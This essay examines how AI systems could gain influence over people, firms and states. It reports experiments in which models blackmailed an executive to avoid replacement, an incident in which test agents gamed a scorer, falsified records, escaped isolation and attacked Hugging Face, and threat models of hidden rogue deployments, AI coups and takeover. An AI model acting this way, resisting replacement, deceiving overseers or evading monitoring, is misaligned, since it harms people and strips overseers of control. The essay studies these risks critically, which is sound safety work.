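People tend to reject AI advice that sounds badly argued, but they often accept false advice that comes with plausible reasons. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. In the contest between AI and human experts, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

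A second opinion would catch some of these errors, but a flattering AI can make people less inclined to get one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people took part in a three-week trial, and most of them discussed personal matters with an AI. Some used a sycophantic version, which tended to agree with and flatter them. People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with a neutral one. The effect was small and came mostly from people feeling understood, not from becoming more certain they were right. A system could therefore gain this kind of influence by making users feel understood, whether or not its advice was good.

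Reliance on an AI is less vulnerable to discovery than hidden persuasion because users usually already know that they are following an AI. They may discover that it makes mistakes, but whether they then stop using it depends on their alternatives. Someone with a good doctor can stop asking a chatbot about symptoms after one bad answer, but people who have no doctor, or who have lost the skill to do a task themselves, may keep using a system they know makes mistakes. Companies that delegate work to AI agents face the same problem on a larger scale.

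An AI assistant can also use a person's trust to get them to do something it is not allowed to do itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant at an AI company, found that a published safety result was misleading. Managers told it to drop the matter, and it had no means of contacting outsiders. It gave the evidence to a junior employee whom it had helped before, told her that other laboratories were relying on the result, and helped her word a post to outside researchers. It also warned her that she was risking her job and said it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. Its concern was legitimate, which makes the case harder to judge. Another AI played the employee, so the simulation shows what a model may try but not whether a real person would go along with it.

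### Payment

People will work for an employer they don't believe or admire, as long as it pays them. To hire people, an AI system needs money, a way to send it and, usually, a person or company that can legally sign contracts.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge. According to the Associated Press (Brooks, 2026), Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself. It arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed. It then read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the job offers (Fortune, 2026). Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona manages them through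 the workplace messaging service Slack, often messaging them outside working hours.

Mona has not been a very good manager. It ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, and on some days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The staff eventually put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". By 11 May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, much of which was spent on setting up.

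Even so, the agent recruited people, who did what it asked though they knew it was an AI and laughed at its mistakes. An AI can clearly keep influencing people through pay after they learn what it is, but it loses that influence if it runs out of money or loses whoever provides its legal standing. At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, where another agent hired two full-time workers, the company is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Andon Labs can therefore withdraw the agents' authority over staff whenever it likes.

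If an agent acted without such a company behind it, banks would want to know who their customer was, and workers would want to know who would pay them. The agent would also have to keep its promises, or it would soon have trouble hiring. In an earlier Andon Labs simulation of a vending machine business, an agent promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. The greater danger is that paid workers often don't know what their work is for. A courier can deliver a parcel without knowing what is in it, so an agent could in principle hire people for a purpose that none of them would accept if they knew the whole plan.

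### Coercion

To coerce someone, an AI system must threaten them with something they fear and make the threat believable. Private information can make this possible, which is why the best-known experiment on AI coercion involves blackmail.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models the job of managing email at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American interests. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. The rate was 15% for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. When the replacement had the same goals and the model had no assigned goal of its own, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. With no replacement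 planned and no conflict over goals, none of the models blackmailed him. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

Anthropic's description of the experiment supports the criticism that the scenario was contrived. The researchers kept revising the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they wrote the emails to suggest that honest appeals would fail and that nobody could overrule the executive in time. The results show that these models' training had not ruled out blackmail, but the rates can't be used to estimate how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no real case when it published them. The experiment also measured only whether models would make a threat. The executive was fictional, and a real one might have switched the system off at once instead of giving in.

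The models may also have recognised that they were in a test and played a part. Anthropic had Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the model having only played along, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

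Later Claude models behave much better on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail. In experiments, training on examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but adding the model's ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to 3%. But good results on one test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%, so at least some of its good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested.

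Something close to coercion has happened outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues report that an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code change. The agent needed somewhere to publish but no secret information. Lynch and colleagues interpret the attack as an attempt to make him reverse his decision.

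Coercion is the hardest of the four kinds of influence to keep up once others know about it. The victim knows from the start and can tell the police, an employer or whoever runs the system. Blackmail also loses its force once the secret is out. It works best against people who cannot risk asking for help, and an AI system can use it only while nobody can shut the system down before it carries out the threat. Restricting what an agent can read and send would prevent many such threats, but it would also make the agent less useful. An email assistant, for example, is useful because it can read a company's messages and answer them without asking first.

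## How AI systems gain influence over firms

An AI system can gain influence over a firm without persuading, paying or threatening anyone, because managers give it permission to act. An assistant that can answer a company's email without asking first, for example, exercises a little of the company's authority. Managers routinely delegate authority to software, as they do to employees and contractors, because delegating saves little time if they still have to approve every message. The system's influence grows when managers rely mainly on its reports to understand the business, and when nobody else in the firm can do or check its work.

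### From permission to dependence

If a furniture maker lets an AI agent order up to €5,000 of timber at a time, the agent can spend the firm's money but has little power over the firm. This is because the manager can lower the limit in an afternoon and can see what the agent bought from the bank statement and the woodpile.

A few months later, the manager has stopped phoning suppliers and reads the agent's weekly summary instead. The manager still picks the supplier, but from a list of three that the agent drew up. In Lazar's terms, the agent now affects both what the manager believes and what options the manager has. It can do this without lying. If it leaves out a cheap sawmill because it can't read the sawmill's website, the firm loses the bargain just as it would if the agent had hidden the sawmill on purpose.

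Then the firm's two timber buyers retire, and the firm doesn't replace them. Nobody is left who knows which sawmills deliver on time or what oak should cost, so the manager is now in the same position as the minister who let go the staff able to check the advice. The manager still has the formal right to stop the agent, but doing so would now halt production, whereas before it took a few phone calls. That gives leverage to anyone able to threaten a stoppage, most likely the company that supplies the agent. If the furniture maker could move its records to a rival agent within a week, it would still depend on AI systems in general, but not on this one.

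Dependence grows faster where mistakes are hard to see. The baristas in Andon Labs' café needed no special knowledge to notice that 120 eggs were useless without a stove, but a flaw in software or research can stay hidden for months. Firms can also use AI to check work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI system has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. A second system can catch the first one's mistakes if it tends to make different ones, but a copy of the same model may miss them and leave the manager with another report that nobody can verify.

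### Doing the work and deciding its direction

AI systems could do all of a firm's work while people still choose its goals, plans and budget. Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of the company's work help to test whether people still make those decisions in firms that use AI.

Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The estimate is for August, and humans still supervise the work.

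These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of work that humans direct. But the much lower figure for leading suggests that Claude does a lot of work that someone else is in charge of. Leading a project also gives less control than deciding which projects the company should have. A system could lead every project at Anthropic while people chose the projects, set their budgets and cancelled the ones they disliked.

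Users outside the company divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Expertise therefore helps people delegate, which gives firms a reason to keep their experts even when an agent can do their old tasks.

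The line between deciding what to do and deciding how to do it is blurry, though. A researcher might ask an agent whether a new training method works. The agent picks the data, the method to compare it with, when to stop and which results to put in the summary. If those choices make a good method look weak, the researcher will probably drop it, and the agent's choices will have determined the researcher's decision.

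Reading everything the agent did would prevent this, but the volume makes that difficult. If an engineer spent a fifth of an eight-hour day reviewing code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same pace would take 72 hours a day. The engineer would have to skim, sample or let another AI system review most of it. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article also describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As Claude's suggestions improve, people have more reason to accept them and get less practice deciding for themselves.

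Claude therefore has a great deal of "power to" inside Anthropic, but the figures don't establish that it has much power over the company. Anthropic's staff can retrain Claude, restrict it or replace it with another version. Better evidence would be how often people overrule Claude and how well they could work for a month without it. Another weakness of the 26% figure is that Anthropic uses ratings by its own models to help estimate how much it relies on them.

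### Why an AI developer comes first

An agent that gained control of an AI developer would control the developer's computers, on which it could run copies of itself, as well as the weights of the developer's models and the training of their successors. These would be far more useful to it than the furniture maker's timber account and workshop. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission.

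In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, who studies the loss of control over AI at METR, sets out the argument for watching AI developers first. An AI agent with an employee's level of access at a developer could draw on an enormous pool of computing power, whereas an agent outside would have to find computing power piece by piece. New models also come out of training every few weeks, and staff hand over research to AI systems as fast as they can. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's computing power from 2028, which would give an agent inside either company even more to draw on.

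Developers also have better defences than a furniture maker. They can record their agents' actions and much of their written reasoning, and they can stop a model everywhere at once or retrain it. In the summer of 2026, however, one developer's defences failed for weeks before they worked.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later spent six days at the company investigating what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and on the messages the agents sent each other.

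The ExploitGym test gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

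The agents developed something like management. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those made during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents also submitted risky plans to the group for approval, and mostly obeyed when others told them to wait or stop. But some duplicated each other's work, and one complained in a message that another had ignored requests to pause.

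The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night. OpenAI says the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores.

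The investigators had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave. Most gave several:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
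| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help the group. Several of the group's projects needed an agent to try an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, and coordinators recruited volunteers, preferably agents with little computing budget left. One volunteer tried to delay for two hours, then went ahead after another agent told it that the result would save hundreds of others. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, which makes this less selfless than it sounds. An agent that had come up with one kind of experiment withdrew from its own when it judged the risk too high. But the group learned things from these experiments that no agent could have learned alone.

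Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Yet over 90% of the agents active during the main part of the attack joined it. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what others were doing, and none of them did. Agents often thought about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. These were small trials of ways to fool the scorer, but they could also have misled the investigators, who were reading the same records.

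OpenAI had some of the information it needed to stop this earlier. Its agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and in late May an OpenAI team saw some of this, along with forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what it meant, so they fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests. The agents didn't need to hide the information from OpenAI's leaders, because the company hadn't put it together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

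Many agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped running at the same time on 12 July, and investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems and, by 19 July, had full administrator access to a research computing cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. It later quarantined the main model's weights and delayed the training of its most advanced models.

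The investigation left much of this unexamined. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which didn't include the company's safeguards, and the period they covered ended on 13 July, before the agents gained control of the cluster. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing. They couldn't run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The scale of the incident is better established than the motives, since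 the investigators checked how complete their records were but did not closely check the labels in the table.

### From a rogue deployment to control of a company

A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents that run persistently without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. The July agents don't quite fit this definition because OpenAI had started them, each with a task and a limited budget, though it didn't know what they were doing. Cotra argues that the next such group could go further. In an essay quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she judges that, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier, the July incident went more than halfway towards a complete takeover by AI. This describes how far AI behaviour has moved and doesn't mean that the chance of a takeover is above 50%.

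Cotra describes a path with five steps. First, a group of AI agents starts a rogue deployment inside a developer. Second, the deployment stays hidden. Third, the group brings in newer and more capable models as they come out of training. Fourth, the company hands over more and more of its work until the group controls the company and the development of future AI. Fifth, governments and armies may by then depend on the company's systems, which would give the group control over them too. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole path would have a 17% chance. At 90% each, it would have a 59% chance. Cotra gives no such numbers, and if a group failed at one company, others could follow elsewhere, so these calculations only show how much depends on the weakest step.

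In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport gives a much less dramatic reading of the incident. An agent, he writes, is a fairly simple program that keeps asking a language model what to do next and then does it. He argues that if a company runs thousands of these steps without supervision, the program will drift from its original purpose, and the company is to blame for the damage. Newport first described the swarm as a standard way of splitting up one long job. He corrected this on 1 September, after readers pointed out that OpenAI had launched many separate agents on separate tasks, and he noted that the model's training for cooperation might make the agents' messages less surprising.

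Newport also objects to treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of a plot. Studies have found that a model's stated reasoning can be unrelated to how it reached its answer, and models have learned from many stories about rebellious machines. These are good reasons not to read much into an agent's excitement or its talk of sacrifice. But the record of the agents' messages and the intrusion still shows what they did, whatever the reasoning meant. One of Newport's readers adds that describing the agents as having goals leads to testable predictions. For example, if they had not expected the scorer to check their methods, they would probably have handed in their answers and stopped. Drift alone doesn't explain why hundreds of agents kept working on the same problem for days.

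#### Starting a rogue deployment

Cotra said in late August that agents would quite likely be able to start a hidden, lasting rogue deployment within six months unless security improved dramatically. Her main evidence is that the July agents collected access and tools they didn't need yet but might use later. In the table, 66 of the 100 agents mentioned shared infrastructure or credentials. She thinks that if one agent had found an easy way to start more agents, it would have told the others, and they would have used it.

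The training explains some of this behaviour. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and that the agents probably learned to contact each other from exercises meant to have them cooperate. Of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A company could avoid combining persistence with impossible tasks, but customers also want agents that persist and cooperate, and the problem isn't limited to hacking tests. Cotra points to a biology task in OpenAI's account that was impossible because a tool was missing, where an agent also broke out of its restrictions and cheated.

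Newport wants companies to stop running such systems and to be legally liable for the harm the systems cause. Another reader replies that agents working for long periods can do things that a person approving every step can't, so firms will keep using them. Anthropic's figures support that reply. Liability could still make companies more careful, and OpenAI has since announced stricter isolation of its agents, tighter control of its weights and more monitoring. Cotra and Newport disagree about what the agents are, but both think the outcome depends on how developers run them.

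#### Staying hidden

The July evidence counts most strongly against this step. The agents did little to hide from people, and Cotra called those that reached OpenAI's cluster "loud". OpenAI's security staff noticed them and shut them down. OpenAI's technical report says that the safeguards on its public products, which were not fully in place during the tests, would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

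Cotra answers that the agents ignored people because they expected a machine to grade them. The same models can discuss a user's family problems in detail, so they know a lot about how people think. She thinks that if the paper they read had said that humans check the results, they might have put the same effort into fooling humans. This is plausible but untested, and nobody outside OpenAI can test it on the main model while its weights are in quarantine. The safeguards are also less reassuring than they seem, because a system that catches agents making no effort to hide may miss agents that try to.

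A rogue deployment would also be hard to spot because, as Cotra describes it, it would be buried under the work that staff have willingly handed to AI agents. Her investigation produced well over a thousand pages of AI-written analysis, full of ordinary mistakes. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if a few of those mistakes had been deliberate, people might have put them down to sloppiness. The furniture maker has the same problem when it can't tell a bad price from a bad supplier.

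None of the roughly 1,200 AI agents in the July attack told a human about it. Patel used to think that such a conspiracy would collapse as soon as one agent did. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, so they tended to react in the same way to the same situation. In a firm with 1,200 employees, people have different consciences, loyalties and grudges, and some of them report wrongdoing. Patel suggests that independently developed models could monitor each other, but Cotra doubts that open models, which anyone can download, could keep up with the most advanced ones. Models from rival leading developers would be closer in capability, but a company would have to give its competitor's model access to its own agents' activity.

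#### Bringing in newer models

A hidden group of AI agents could send instructions to a new model as soon as it started work, or corrupt the data the company used to train it. Cotra thinks this would let the group benefit from AI progress, whether fast or slow. The July agents did pass work on to others. When the agent that had started the message board was running out of budget, it gave its notes to another agent with the same task and more time. By Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model found the old messages on 19 July and built on them.

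Leaving notes is much easier than changing what a future model wants. It is also unclear why agents that wanted to pass a test would try to make a later model loyal, since its loyalty can't improve a score they have already received. Cotra answers that a group set up to help others cheat would change over time, and that the versions best at keeping themselves going would last. That could happen, but nothing in July lasted long enough to test it. Of the five steps, this one has the least evidence.

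#### Controlling the company

Administrator access to a cluster gave the agents far less power than control of OpenAI would have. They kept their power to use the computers only until people noticed. The company then stopped the tests, cut off the agents and delayed its training runs, and the agents couldn't prevent any of it.

Patel is less sure that people noticed everything. Platformer quotes him as saying that the public evidence doesn't rule out agents having set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July, or having copied their own weights out of the company. He doubts that either happened. METR's investigation ended too early to settle the question.

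To control a company for long, a rogue group would need the company to become dependent in the way the furniture maker did. The group couldn't openly give orders to the staff, but it could shape what they knew by writing the security reports, the test results and the comparisons between models. It might not care if the board went on choosing products and prices, because it would be enough to control which models the company trained and which warnings reached the people in charge. How close a developer is to this depends on how much of its checking people can still do themselves, which neither the 90% figure nor the 26% figure measures.

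#### Controlling those who depend on it

A developer's models work inside thousands of other firms, so whoever controls the developer could affect all of them, but they would find it harder to hide because many more people would see the results. A bank keeps its own records, and its auditors and customers would notice missing money even if they knew nothing about AI. A rogue group could control the bank only if the bank couldn't do without the developer's models, or didn't notice a problem until it was too late to switch. A bank that gives the same work to models from two developers, and keeps some staff who can do it by hand, can compare the results and drop the supplier whose work looks wrong, without needing to know the cause.

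## How AI systems gain influence over states

A government has more ways than a bank to resist a supplier it distrusts, because it makes the law, collects taxes and commands an army. But it relies on people to do these things. A president who orders an arrest needs a police officer to make it, a prosecutor to bring charges and a judge to hear the case, and any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Some of the troops carried out their orders slowly or not at all, and within hours lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down. Armed drones built to obey the president would have carried out the same orders without delay.

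### Where people can refuse

A state's power depends on obedient officials and soldiers, and on revenue, information and force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need other people to provide all of these. If AI systems do this work instead, there are no longer people in those jobs who could refuse orders.

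Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour would remove this limit and let a leader, for example, enforce minor rules only against opponents. Officials can also limit a government by reporting orders they think are illegitimate, which matters most in bodies whose job is to check the government, such as electoral commissions.

Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with autonomous weapons would not need to win soldiers over. The plotter would not need to automate the whole army either, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out of it.

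Workers and taxpayers have influence over a government because it depends on them for revenue, and they can strike or refuse to pay. A government funded mainly by taxes on a few AI companies would need its citizens less and have less to fear from a strike. Advisers and analysts have influence because a ruler learns about most of the country from their reports. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, whoever controlled it could tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded.

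AI systems that replace soldiers could still refuse unlawful orders if developers trained them to, and they might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training would decide which orders to refuse once, in advance, for every copy. Soldiers each judge an order when they receive it and, unlike copies of one model, may reach different conclusions.

### Three risk factors for a coup

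Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They argue that three developments would then make coups much more likely, even in established democracies.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal only to a country's leaders, which could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one example, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. Nobody may notice the gap until the head of state gives an illegal order.

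An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. The person most likely to plant one is an executive of a leading AI company, who could have the company's current systems build it into the next generation. That generation would pass it on, until secretly loyal systems were designing weapons for the army. Even a thorough inspection of the weapons might come too late, because the loyalty would have been planted years earlier. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. It also thinks that planting a loyalty in a prominent model today without colleagues noticing would be very hard.

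The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Rising costs may leave only a few developers at the frontier, and within each, a few executives or officials may keep the strongest systems for themselves, citing security. At present, anyone who tries to build a private army needs many workers over a long time, and some of them will reveal the plan. Someone with sole access to AI that could design weapons and run the factories would need far fewer workers.

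All three come from thinking about human plotters. They apply unevenly to a misaligned AI system that acts for itself:

| Risk factor | With a human plotter | With a misaligned AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal only to leaders | Gives the plotter staff who won't refuse | Real loyalty to a leader gets in its way, but the absence of people who could refuse helps it |
| Hidden loyalties | Somebody has to plant them | Training can produce a hidden goal that nobody planted |
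| Exclusive access | A few people keep the best systems for themselves | It always has access to its own abilities, and gains if no other system can match them |

The problem of hidden loyalty carries over most directly to misaligned systems. To an inspector, a system that conceals its own goals looks much like one that conceals whom it serves, so audits that search models for hidden objectives would help against both. A plotter has to give orders, obtain access and keep colleagues quiet, which leaves evidence for investigators. A goal that arises by accident leaves no such evidence, but it may be muddled or differ from one model to the next, whereas a plotter can give every system the same instructions.

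Rules about who may command an AI system protect only against people plotting to seize power. Sharing access to the best models also protects mainly against such people, because it lets others defend themselves. If the shared model is itself misaligned, wider access only spreads it to more places.

AI systems could also take power through a coup started by people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that people might unknowingly stage a coup with AI systems only pretending to be loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

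The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of reasoning about machines that don't yet exist and the history of coups that people carried out without them. Armies are also cautious about buying new technology, though Forethought argues that competition with rival states, or a war, could push them to buy too fast. That seems right for wartime, when speed can matter more to a commander than the risk of a coup years later.

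### The company chief

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* turns these ideas into a story. It is set in the same imagined world as the group's best-known work, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

In one fictional scenario, set in July 2027, the chief executive of an AI company called OpenBrain expects the government to push him aside. He has private access to an AI system that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations. He gets extra access to the company's computers from a few compliant employees by telling them he is investigating spies, and the system secretly makes OpenBrain's next model loyal to him. The president then sets up a committee to oversee the company, but the model is already advising the committee's members. It talks the ambitious ones out of seizing more control and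 helps persuade the government to hand rival companies' computers to OpenBrain. The rivals demand an audit, which finds nothing. By late 2028, the model is in use throughout the economy, the government and the army's weapons supply. The chief executive rules from behind an elected president without having staged a coup, as Japan's shoguns ruled from behind an emperor.

The team's guesses at the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems don't take over first. The overall probability is therefore lower. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30%, for example, the range would be 1.4% to 14%. The guesses also leave out small groups and cover any route to dictatorship, not just this one.

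This route assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what goals a system has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief wants power enough to take it. The team admits to some tension between the first two assumptions, since it is hard to be sure of having set a goal that one can't inspect. Many safety researchers doubt the first. The story also relies heavily on the commanding lead, since the rivals' audit fails only because their models are too weak to see through OpenBrain's.

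Employees might also have stopped the chief's plan in August 2027 if several of them had been required to approve his access and one had asked for evidence of the spies. The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent this kind of takeover, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies and, later, monitoring of all their staff that not even the chief can switch off.

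This story looks the same from the outside as one in which a misaligned AI uses the chief and later discards him. In both, the chief gets good advice, his rivals stumble and his influence grows. Even he can't tell which story he is in. The team hopes this uncertainty will deter anyone tempted to try, though it may not deter a man who is sure of his own judgment.

### Maven and the Minab school

The US military already relies on AI to help choose targets. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to do it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

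The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so nobody had to approve a target that quickly, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as reducing hours or days of planning to minutes.

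On that first day, missiles hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were responsible. A U.S. Senate letter (2026) cites press reports that investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

The fullest account of what went wrong comes from Bloomberg, based on officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells it in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. New walls had separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst spotted the changes in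 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had since cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to Maven. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that an ordinary human mistake was more likely. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) compares the strike to two American attacks in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, that killed civilians. But Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI among the causes and said that some staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't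 responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, while David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The false entry was a human error, already years old when the war began, and people decided to cut the staff who might have caught it. Maven probably made the pace possible, and with it the habit of assuming that the software had checked what nobody else had time to check. Any officer who had to approve the target could have overruled Maven, but that right is of little use to someone with neither the time nor the information to use it. None of them did, and the one person known to have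 noticed the problem had written it down seven years earlier, where the officers wouldn't see it.

None of this gives Maven power over the US military in Lazar's sense, since it has no aims of its own and commanders could have gone back to slower methods. Instead, they have come to rely on it more. Hudson points out that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent, funded programme in March, while still investigating the strike. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, and Palantir has added a function that searches for reasons to reject a target. Such a check might well have saved the school, because commercial satellite images already showed what it was. But having one piece of software review another also gives people even less reason to check for themselves.

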